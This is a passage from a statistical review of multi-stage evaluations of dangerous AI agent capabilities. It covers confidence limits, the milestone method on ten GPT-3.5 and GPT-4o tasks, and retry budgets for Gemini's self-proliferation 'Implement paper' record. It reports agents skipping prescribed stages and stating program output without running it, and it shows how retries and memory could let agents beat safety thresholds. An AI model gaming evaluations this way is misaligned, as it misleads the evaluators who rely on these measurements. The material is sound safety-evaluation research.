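Redundant systems are a closer match, because they fail only if every component fails, just as an agent succeeds only if it passes every stage. Moore, Harter and Snead (1980), in *Comparison of Monte Carlo Techniques for Obtaining System-Reliability Confidence Limits*, simulated such a system with three parallel components and a true reliability of 99.8%. If the components are alike, each fails about 12% of the time, so the system's failure probability is a product of three small probabilities, like the success probability of an agent with three hard stages.

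The simplest method from Moore and colleagues drew each component's reliability from a normal distribution. Its 90% intervals contained the true value in only 70.5% of repetitions, and its 99% intervals in 90.2%. For three components in series, the 90% intervals contained it in 86.2%. They call the method optimistic, which for a redundant system means that it understates the chance of joint failure. They worked with component lifetimes, not passes and failures, so the exact percentages don't apply to agents. The same problem still arises with agents, because estimates of small probabilities are skewed and a normal distribution is symmetric.

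A small count in one proportion can make an interval unreliable, even with a large sample. DiCiccio, Romano and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence*, studied surveys that estimate how many people have had a disease. The estimate combines three proportions. In their main example, these were 50 positive tests among 3,300 participants, 2 false positives among 401 people known not to have had the disease, and 103 true positives among 122 people known to have had it. Over 100,000 simulated surveys, nominal 95% intervals had the following coverage.

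| Method | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 90.4% | 1.85 points |
| Simple bootstrap | 89.5% | 1.86 points |
| Corrected bootstrap | 89.5% | 1.91 points |
| Separate exact intervals, combined | 100% | 2.70 points |

The last method is the counterpart of multiplying separate stage limits, and its intervals are likewise safe but wider than necessary. DiCiccio and colleagues recommend intervals that contain every value a suitable test fails to reject. Their exact version always has at least the nominal coverage because it uses the worst case over the other parameters, as Buehler's construction does. In their simulations, faster approximate versions had coverage close to 95% but could fall below it.

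The best method depends on the system. In *Comparison of three methods for calculating lower confidence limits on system reliability*, Martz and Duran (1985) used 20 simulated systems to compare the bootstrap, a Bayesian method and "Maximus", a method developed by a US working group on nuclear weapons reliability. Maximus gives conservative limits, according to *Lower confidence bounds on system reliability using component data*. It generally did best for larger series systems with few tests per component. The Bayesian method did best for such systems when there were more tests, and the bootstrap did best for highly reliable, redundant systems.

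If any stage has no observed successes, the bootstrap's upper limit is zero, so its success with redundant systems doesn't justify using it for agents that seldom pass a stage. For an agent that passes each of four stages 10% of the time, with ten runs per stage, the upper limit is zero in 82% of repetitions, so coverage is at most 18%.

### Ten tasks with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o

In 2024, Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method on ten tasks that agents could complete often enough for a direct count of successes. The agents ran on two older models, GPT-3.5 for four tasks and GPT-4o for six. In one task, the agent had to work out who had failed to give a present in a Secret Santa exchange. In another, it had to follow a trail of puzzles through a set of folders. The researchers deliberately chose tasks in which each stage depends on the one before, which favours the method.

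The tasks had between two and eight stages each, 32 in all. Each agent made 100 runs at every stage and 100 end-to-end runs. The single-stage runs at later stages started from the agent's own earlier successes. In both kinds of run, the agent was prompted to submit an answer at each stage, and a run that used up its 30 messages counted as a failure.

The researchers then graded the same end-to-end runs in two ways. Strict grading required the right answer at every stage, in the right order, and a correct final answer. Final-answer grading required only a correct final answer. The upper limits in the table are 97.5% credible limits from the stage runs. The last column gives the expert's score converted from bits to a probability.

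| Task (number of stages) | Stage estimate | Upper limit | Observed, strict | Observed, final answer | Expert score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script (2) | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Debugging program (2) | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% | 5.0% |
| Marathon pace (2) | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% | 0.0% |
| Collatz sequence (3) | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% | 13.8% |
| Secret Santa (3) | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% | 1.7% |
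| Scavenger hunt (5) | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Food sales (2) | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% | 5.5% |
| Fibonacci square (3) | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% | 1.7% |
| Freon volume (2) | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Double then double (8) | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |

Under strict grading, nine of the ten intervals contained the observed rate. Under final-answer grading, only three did, and the observed rate was above the upper limit of the other seven.

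### Why the final-answer rates were higher

Both sets of observed rates come from the same 1,000 end-to-end runs, so luck in those runs cannot explain the difference between them. The agents gave the right final answer in 582 runs but followed the prescribed stages in only 461 of them. Multiplying stage rates misses the other 121, or 21% of the successes. Scavenger hunt and Freon volume account for 33 of these each.

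Agents bypassed stages in several ways. In one mathematics problem, the designers expected a speed in kilometres per hour, but the agent worked in marathons per hour. In another task, a stage had only twelve possible answers, so an agent that had failed the previous stage still had a one in twelve chance of guessing correctly. Agents also sometimes stated the output of a long program without having run it. Separately, an agent could solve a stage but forget to submit the answer, a recording fault that lowers the estimate.

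The seven misses are not equally convincing, because an observed rate based on 100 runs has its own error. For Marathon pace and Collatz sequence, the gap between the stage estimate and the final-answer rate is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so chance could explain it. The ratio is 2.5 for Secret Santa and above 4 for Scavenger hunt, Food sales and Freon volume. For Agent script, if the true rate were at the upper limit of 0.3%, the probability of three or more successes in 100 runs would be only 0.4%. This leaves five tasks as evidence against the method, which is half of a set chosen to suit it.

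### The miss under strict grading

The strict results are more favourable, though ten tasks are too few to confirm 97.5% coverage. Limits with a true coverage of only 80% would still have a 38% chance of containing the observed rate in at least nine of the ten tasks. A single miss also does not indicate a fault. If the stage estimate and the observed rate have similar standard errors, the observed rate will be above a valid 97.5% limit in about 8% of comparisons because both figures vary, which is about one miss in ten tasks.

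The interval that missed was the one for Agent script, whose upper limit of 0.3% was below the observed end-to-end rate of 1%. That rate comes from one success in 100 runs, which gives an exact 95% interval from 0.03% to 5.4%. This range includes both the stage estimate and its upper limit. If the true rate were 0.3%, 100 runs would produce at least one success 26% of the time. Højmark and colleagues treated the observed 1% as the true rate when they judged the stage-based interval, which makes the miss look more decisive than it is.

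There is still good reason to distrust the 0.3%, because all 100 second-stage runs started from just seven poor first-stage solutions. The published estimate and limit match what uniform priors give if all of those runs failed. If the runs are independent, 100 failures give an upper limit of 3.6% on the second-stage success rate. But if the starting solution largely decides the outcome, the runs are effectively only seven tests, and seven failures give a limit of 41%. Multiplying this by the first stage's separate limit of 13.9% gives 5.7%, well above the observed rate.

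Double then double nearly produced a second miss, for a different reason. With uniform priors, eight stages and 100 runs per stage, the upper limit is at most 96.6%, even if the agent passes every stage run. If an agent had also completed all 100 end-to-end runs, its 100% success rate would have been above the interval and counted as a miss.

### Success rates too low to check

No task in the experiment had an observed rate below 1%, and under strict grading nine of the ten had rates of 20% or more. The comparison needed some end-to-end successes, so the experiment could not test the method at rates such as 1 in 10,000, where evaluators would rely on it.

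The errors could be proportionally much larger when agents rarely complete the prescribed stages. Apart from Agent script, the final-answer rate was at most about twice the stage estimate. But suppose a shortcut lets an agent finish a task in 1% of attempts. The shortcut adds little to the success rate if the agent completes the prescribed stages half the time, but if it completes them once in 10,000 attempts, the true rate is about 100 times the product of the estimated stage probabilities.

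Good strict results also do not support the transport assumption for hand-written starts like those in the DeepMind study, because the later stages began from the agent's own successes. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues found that hand-written starts could raise or lower the estimates.

### The results for expert help

The scores from expert help were too low on all ten tasks, including the doubling exercise discussed earlier ("Double then double" in the table). The highest was 13.8%, for "Collatz sequence", which the agent solved 76% of the time.

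The method's estimates were consistently too low, and they also ranked the tasks hardly better than chance. The rank correlation between the expert scores and the final-answer rates in the table is about 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. For example, Freon volume had a lower expert score than Agent script, although agents solved Freon volume in 91% of runs and Agent script in 3%.

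The researchers also tested a remedy in which the expert counts how many proposals at each step would make progress. With ten proposals per step and three runs per task, the product of these fractions was within ten percentage points of the strict rate on eight of the ten tasks. The product was 98% for Double then double. It was least accurate on Freon volume, where it was 24%, compared with a strict rate of 58% and a final-answer rate of 91%. This is a clear improvement on the bit score, but like the milestone experiment, it provides little evidence about success rates far below 1%.

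### Whether repeated runs behave like coin flips

Every confidence limit from a binomial formula assumes that runs are independent and have the same probability of success. Large collections of repeated runs from 2026 allow a partial check of this assumption. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects. They tested three models with two sets of supporting software and two sampling settings, and ran the whole benchmark ten times with each combination. The best and worst of the ten scores for each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

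That spread is about what independent runs would produce. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on average with one of the software packages. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that it would solve 15.5% of the tasks on all five of five attempts. If every task had the same 34.4% success rate, that figure would be 0.5%, so the tasks must differ greatly in difficulty. If their success rates follow a beta distribution that matches the 34.4% and 15.5% figures, independent runs would give the benchmark score a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, compared with the observed 1.5. For Devstral-2, the same calculation gives 1.2 points, compared with the observed 1.1.

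A fault that raised or lowered all the results in one pass through the benchmark would have made the observed values larger. They show no sign of such a fault, although a standard deviation estimated from ten scores is itself uncertain by about a quarter. The comparison also would not detect a fault that affects one task at a time.

The runs varied even when the researchers set the model always to choose its most probable next word fragment, which in theory makes every run identical. Small numerical differences in the computing hardware and software made the runs diverge, often within the first few percent of the text. The success rate at this setting may also differ from the rate with normal random sampling. With the other software package, DeepSWE-preview solved 20.4% of tasks at this setting and 31.4% with random sampling, so an upper limit from one setting does not apply to the other.

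### Agreement between runs of the same task

Another data set seems at first to contradict independence. METR, a research non-profit, estimates the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. When a model attempted the same task repeatedly, all its runs had the same outcome in 83% of cases. The expected figure would be about 60% if runs were independent and the success rate depended only on the model and the task's human completion time.

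The excess can arise even when one run has no effect on another. Suppose two tasks each take a person an hour, and an agent always solves one and never solves the other. Its runs on each task will always agree, but if an evaluator already knows the task's success rate, the result of one run adds no information about the next. Nguyen and Fithian assume that runs are independent for a given model and task. They add a correlation to their formula because human time and their estimates of difficulty and ability do not fully describe the model and task.

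For stage tests, the lesson concerns the choice of prepared starts. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* gives the variance of an average over M tasks with N runs each as

(variance between tasks + average variance within a task/N)/M.

More runs per task reduce only the second term. The same formula applies to M starts at one stage. In the earlier example of tidy and messy directories, estimating the average stage 2 rate of 45% from ten runs in one randomly chosen directory gives a standard error of 37 percentage points. Using one run from each of ten randomly chosen directories reduces it to 16 points. If all ten runs come from one start, their agreement can make the estimate look far more reliable than it is.

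### Runs in the same batch

Runs that start together may share a server, a software version or a temporary fault. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, looked for this effect in two releases of METR's data by grouping runs that started close together into batches. If these shared conditions affect success, two runs of a task should both succeed more often when they come from the same batch than when they come from different batches.

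Zhao's estimates of the extra correlation were close to zero, but their intervals were wide: −0.04 (−0.18 to 0.09) in the newer release and 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) in the older one. In simulations with a true extra correlation of 0.1, the test detected it only 5% to 13% of the time, so the results do not rule out a correlation of about that size.

A correlation of 0.1 between runs in the same batch would raise the upper limits for the small records used here. Suppose the ten runs at each stage form one batch, and the success rate varies between batches according to a beta distribution that gives this correlation. The upper limit for a stage with ten failures then rises from 30.8% to about 44%, and the joint limit for the forty-failure record rises from 1 in 16,600 to about 1 in 4,000. An evaluator can avoid most of this problem by spreading each stage's runs over several days and machines.

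### Whether success early in an attempt predicts success later

METR's repeated runs also offer some indirect evidence on whether success at one stage of an attempt makes success at later stages more likely, which would make the joint limit too low. If a good plan helps an agent throughout an attempt, the runs that survive the early part will mostly be those with good plans, so the risk of failure will fall as the attempt goes on.

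Zhao compares pairs of runs with single runs on longer tasks to test whether the risk of failure falls during an attempt. If the risk per minute of human work is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. The chance of two successes is lower than that of the single longer success if the risk falls during the attempt, and higher if the risk rises.

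None of Zhao's main analyses found clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. For the five strongest models in the older release, the results pointed against a constant or falling risk, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. The newer release gave the same result for three of the five models that allowed this comparison. But when Zhao used only tasks whose human times came from timed attempts, this result held for none of the ten strongest models.

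This is mild evidence against strong helpful links on ordinary software tasks. It assumes that a two-hour task is a one-hour task continued for another hour, which the data cannot confirm. If longer tasks are harder per minute, two successes on the shorter task will be relatively common even when the risk within each attempt is constant. Zhao proposes repeated runs on successively longer portions of the same task, which would remove this ambiguity.

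## A published record of failures re-examined for repeated attempts

The record of forty failures, with its published limit of 1 in 2,700, comes from DeepMind's tests of two Gemini 1.0 models on the task "Implement paper". The task was part of a set on self-proliferation, an agent's ability to acquire resources and improve itself. Google's technical report on the models, *Gemini* (2023), says the agents were not close to succeeding on most tasks of this kind.

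That limit applies to a single attempt, but people can run a released model as often as they like. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) notes that developers serve hundreds of millions of users a day and that repeated sampling makes harmful results more likely. In October 2026, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues found that if every failure erases all progress, an agent could make 185 tries before the same record no longer rules out a 1% chance of completing the task. If the agent keeps its progress, the number is 10.

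Both figures concern models from 2023, and agents have since become much better at reproducing research. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra fully reproduced 13 of 93 papers in one benchmark. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Hughes (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter agent that did better on replication tasks than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The old record still shows how much a safety claim depends on what happens after a failure.

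### Tries and resets

In Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' model, an agent has a budget of B tries, each a single run at one stage. A success moves the agent to the next stage, and a failure sends it back to its last checkpoint, the most recent point at which the task saved progress. If the task has no checkpoints, every failure returns the agent to the beginning, whereas if there is a checkpoint after every stage, the agent stays at the same stage and loses only the try.

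Engineers distinguish the same two cases for computer jobs interrupted by a crash. *Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over* (Asmussen, Fiorini and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of copying a file over a connection where every break discards the partial copy. The paper proves that if jobs can be arbitrarily long, starting over produces a heavy-tailed distribution of total times, in which extremely long times are much more common than under an exponential distribution.

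For an AI agent, the person running it often decides which case applies. Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, can restore an agent's saved state and files from a checkpoint after an error. Anyone can do much the same by copying the agent's working directory after each success. A defender can have the opposite effect, for example by noticing a failed intrusion and cutting off the agent's network access.

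### The chance of completion within a budget

Suppose a task has k stages and the agent passes each with probability p. If a failure erases everything, the agent needs k successes in a row. The last of them can fall on any try from number k to number B, which gives B − k + 1 possible positions. The tries in each position all succeed with probability p^k, so the chance of completion is at most

(B − k + 1) p^k, or about Bp^k

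when B is large and completion is rare.

If a failure erases nothing, the agent needs k successes anywhere among its B tries. There are C(B, k) ways to choose those tries, and each choice succeeds throughout with probability p^k. For large B, C(B, k) is close to B^k/k!, so the chance of completion is about

(Bp)^k/k!

as long as Bp is small. The division by k! reflects the fixed order of the stages, since the earliest of the chosen tries must be the success at stage 1, the next the success at stage 2, and so on.

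Doubling the budget for a four-stage task therefore doubles the risk if each failure erases all progress, but multiplies it by 16 if the agent keeps its progress.

### The budgets for the Gemini record

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to the Gemini record by looking for the largest budget that keeps the risk below 1% at every set of stage rates compatible with forty failures. As before, the product of such rates is highest when every stage has a success rate of 8.81%, which gives the joint limit of 1 in 16,600.

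| What a failure erases | Largest budget for a 1% risk | Method |
|---|---|---|
| All progress | 169 tries | Formula |
| All progress | 185 tries | Computer-assisted proof |
| All progress | 166 complete attempts | Exact calculation |
| Nothing | 10 tries | Exact calculation |

The first figure comes from multiplying B − 3 by 1/16,600, which stays below 1% up to B = 169. This slightly overstates the risk, because a completing run of four successes must start at the beginning of the task. Unless the run starts on the first try, the try before it must have failed. At a success rate of 8.81%, a try fails 91% of the time, so the true budget is almost a tenth larger.

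Proving the figure of 185 required a computer search because equal rates are no longer quite the worst case. Rates of 8.3%, 8.9%, 9.0% and 9.0% give a risk of 0.998% over 185 tries, compared with 0.995% for equal rates. An agent with these rates fails slightly more often at the first stage, where a failure wastes only one try. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues divided the possible rates into about 1.3 million boxes and showed that the risk stays below 1% throughout each box. They rounded so that errors could only raise the calculated risk. At 186 tries, equal rates give a risk above 1%.

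A complete attempt starts at the beginning and ends at the first failure or when the whole task is done. At the worst-case rates, each attempt takes 1.1 tries on average, so 166 complete attempts use about 182 tries, close to the budget of 185. If the agent's success rate were 1 in 2,700, the limit published by Phuong and colleagues, it could make only 27 complete attempts before the risk passed 1%.

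The 97.5% confidence level holds for all budgets and risk levels at once, so an evaluator can make several claims from the same record. The middle column below uses the formula.

| Accepted risk | Tries if a failure erases everything | Tries if the agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,663 | 20 |
| 1% | 169 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 19 | 6 |

The guarantee applies to each model separately, so an evaluator who makes the claim for both Gemini models could be wrong about at least one in up to 5% of repetitions. The guarantee also requires that DeepMind fixed the number of runs in advance and that the runs were independent.

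### Why keeping progress matters so much

An agent with an 8.81% success rate at every stage needs about 11 tries on average to pass each stage. If it keeps its progress after a failure, it finishes four stages in about 45 tries on average. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs about 18,200. Its chance of finishing within 100 tries is 98% in the first case and 0.5% in the second.

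The joint limit is small because it is the product of four rates. That product matters much less for an agent that keeps its progress, since the agent never has to pass four stages in a row. It can fail at each stage as often as the budget allows, so the risk in long campaigns depends mainly on the individual rates. Forty stage runs give only weak limits on those rates.

More testing therefore also helps less when the agent keeps its progress. With twenty failures per stage instead of ten, the number of tries allowed at a 1% risk rises from 169 to 2,427 if failures erase everything, but only from 10 to 19 if the agent keeps its progress. Doubling the runs roughly halves the worst-case rate, which reduces its fourth power about 15-fold but allows only about twice as many tries at each stage.

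Like the joint limit, the budget depends on how many stages the evaluator divides the task into. Ten failures at each of six stages would give a budget of 222,455 tries with resets and 31 without.

The smaller figure is the better guide for most computer tasks. Progress on implementing a paper consists largely of code and notes, which survive a failed attempt unless someone deletes them. AISI's *More compute, more capability* contrasts several short attempts with one long run in which the agent can explore and fix its mistakes. Short runs can miss successes that need a larger token budget. No model AISI tested could complete the simulated network attack "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens, and about 8% of the tasks in its suite of narrower cyber tests needed at least 10 million.

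### Conditions on the agent

The budgets hold only if the agent's behaviour meets three conditions:

- It passes every stage in order, with no shortcut and no other route to the goal.
- Every try counts towards the budget, and no progress survives a failure except what the checkpoints save.
- After every possible history of the campaign, its chance of passing the next stage is no higher than its success rate from the prepared start.

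The last condition is the strict form of the transport assumption. The agent can adapt, remember earlier tries and receive guidance from a user, but none of this may raise its chance of success at any stage above the measured rate. A hidden factor that acts throughout a campaign, like the one described earlier, also violates the condition. Because stage runs do not test this condition, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues present their budgets as a conditional calculation rather than a finding about the Gemini models.

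A capable agent could break the first condition by finding another way through a stage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) corrects for stages with several independent routes, where the agent fails only if every route fails. Suppose each of the four stages has three routes with a success rate of 8.81% each, and the evaluator tested only one. If the agent can try all three in a single run, its true success rate per stage is 24%, and it completes the task in 0.34% of complete attempts, 57 times the joint limit. The number of complete attempts that keeps the risk within 1% then falls from 166 to two. Højmark and colleagues observed bypassed stages, so this is a practical concern.

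Memory can cause even larger errors. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* gives formulas for an agent that has to guess a code at each step. If it guesses blindly among twelve possibilities, each try succeeds with probability 1/12, however many have failed. If it crosses off wrong guesses, its chance of success rises with every failure until only one possibility is left. With four codes and no lost progress, blind guessing takes 48 tries on average and crossing off wrong guesses takes 26.

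Suppose every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but it remembers the codes it has found and the guesses it has ruled out. From a prepared start, its first guess succeeds 8.3% of the time. It therefore fails all forty such runs with probability 3.1%, and the record cannot exclude such an agent. During a campaign, a wrong guess at stage 4 uses only four tries, three to get back there with known codes and one for the guess. Even if the agent guesses wrong eleven times at every stage, it finishes on try 114. The reanalysis would put the risk that it succeeds within 185 tries below 1%, although it is certain to succeed.

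This kind of memory matters much less with a budget of 10 tries. If the agent keeps its progress, crossing off wrong guesses raises its chance of finishing within 10 tries from 0.7% to just over 1%. This is another reason to prefer the smaller budget for an agent that might learn from its failures.

Real agents vary in how much they learn within a campaign, and some of the benefit of retrying needs no memory. *Hippo* (2026) reports that an agent without memory succeeded in 64.3% of its attempts at web tasks and completed 73.6% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of long chains of coding requests, reports that eight independent attempts completed 12 to 30 percentage points more chains than the first attempt alone. The model already allows for such gains because it counts every try. The third condition fails only if the chance of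 success per try improves.

There is some evidence of such improvement. In a robot experiment described in *MemBodied* (2026), two controllers had to find out by trial which way round to insert batteries. After a first wrong try, the controller with memory completed the task in 20 of 23 cases, usually on the next attempt, compared with 8 of 20 for the controller without memory. But *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) found that keeping a record of a failed puzzle run did not raise agents' completion rate on a retry. In 24 summaries of their failures, the agents advised resuming the failed plan 15 times and never proposed a different one. *SEAR* (2026) reports that a library of saved experience helps most when a model already succeeds sometimes, and adds little when it almost always fails. An agent that failed all forty runs may therefore gain little from memory, though its successors may gain more.

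### How many failures a large budget requires

An evaluator can also start from a budget of tries and calculate how many failed runs are needed to support it. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a four-stage task with a budget of a million tries and an accepted risk of 1 in 10,000, again at 97.5% confidence. About 1,200 failed stage runs are enough if failures erase all progress, but about 16 million, or 16 times the budget, are needed if the agent keeps its progress. Their formula also covers a single checkpoint.

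| Where the task saves progress | Failures needed | Division among the stages |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1,200 | 290 at each |
| After stage 3 | 7,900 | 2,650 at each of the first three |
| After stage 2 | 31,000 | 7,800 at each |
| After every stage | 16 million | 4 million at each |

Doubling the budget doubles the number of failures when there is a checkpoint after every stage. With no checkpoints, the number of failures grows with the fourth root of the budget, so doubling the budget increases it by only 19%.

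Even the 1,200 failures may be hard to get. An agent that passes each stage once in 1,000 tries has a risk of about one in a million over the whole campaign, a hundredth of the accepted level. It would still have a 69% chance of passing at least one of the stage runs, and the rule would then support no claim.

Steps that always succeed, such as a scripted setup, can reduce the number of failures needed. If a task begins with such a step, every return to the beginning uses an extra try, which leaves the agent fewer chances at the hard stages. In an example with three hard stages and three certain steps, one of them at the start, accounting for this lowers the number of failures needed for a 1% risk over 100 tries from 78 to 63.

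The last column of the table applies the earlier result that equal division is best in the limit of very rare success, but only to the stages that still limit the agent. With a checkpoint after stage 3, the fourth stage does not limit the agent, because at these rates an agent that reached it would almost certainly pass it within a million tries. Testing that stage therefore adds almost nothing. For smaller budgets, there is a transition in which such a stage should get some runs, but fewer than the others.

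Dividing the runs equally among the stages is optimal at every budget if the agent keeps all its progress. Otherwise it is optimal only in the limit, although the loss can be tiny. In one example, a two-stage task with three tries and no checkpoints, the best plan gives the first stage 48.65% of the runs, and an equal split needs about 0.03% more runs in total.

The result also assumes that every run fails and that all runs cost the same. When the rates to be excluded are small, the joint limit depends on the product of the numbers of runs. If costs differ between stages, the cheapest plan then spends the same amount on each limiting stage, so a stage whose runs cost four times as much gets a quarter as many.
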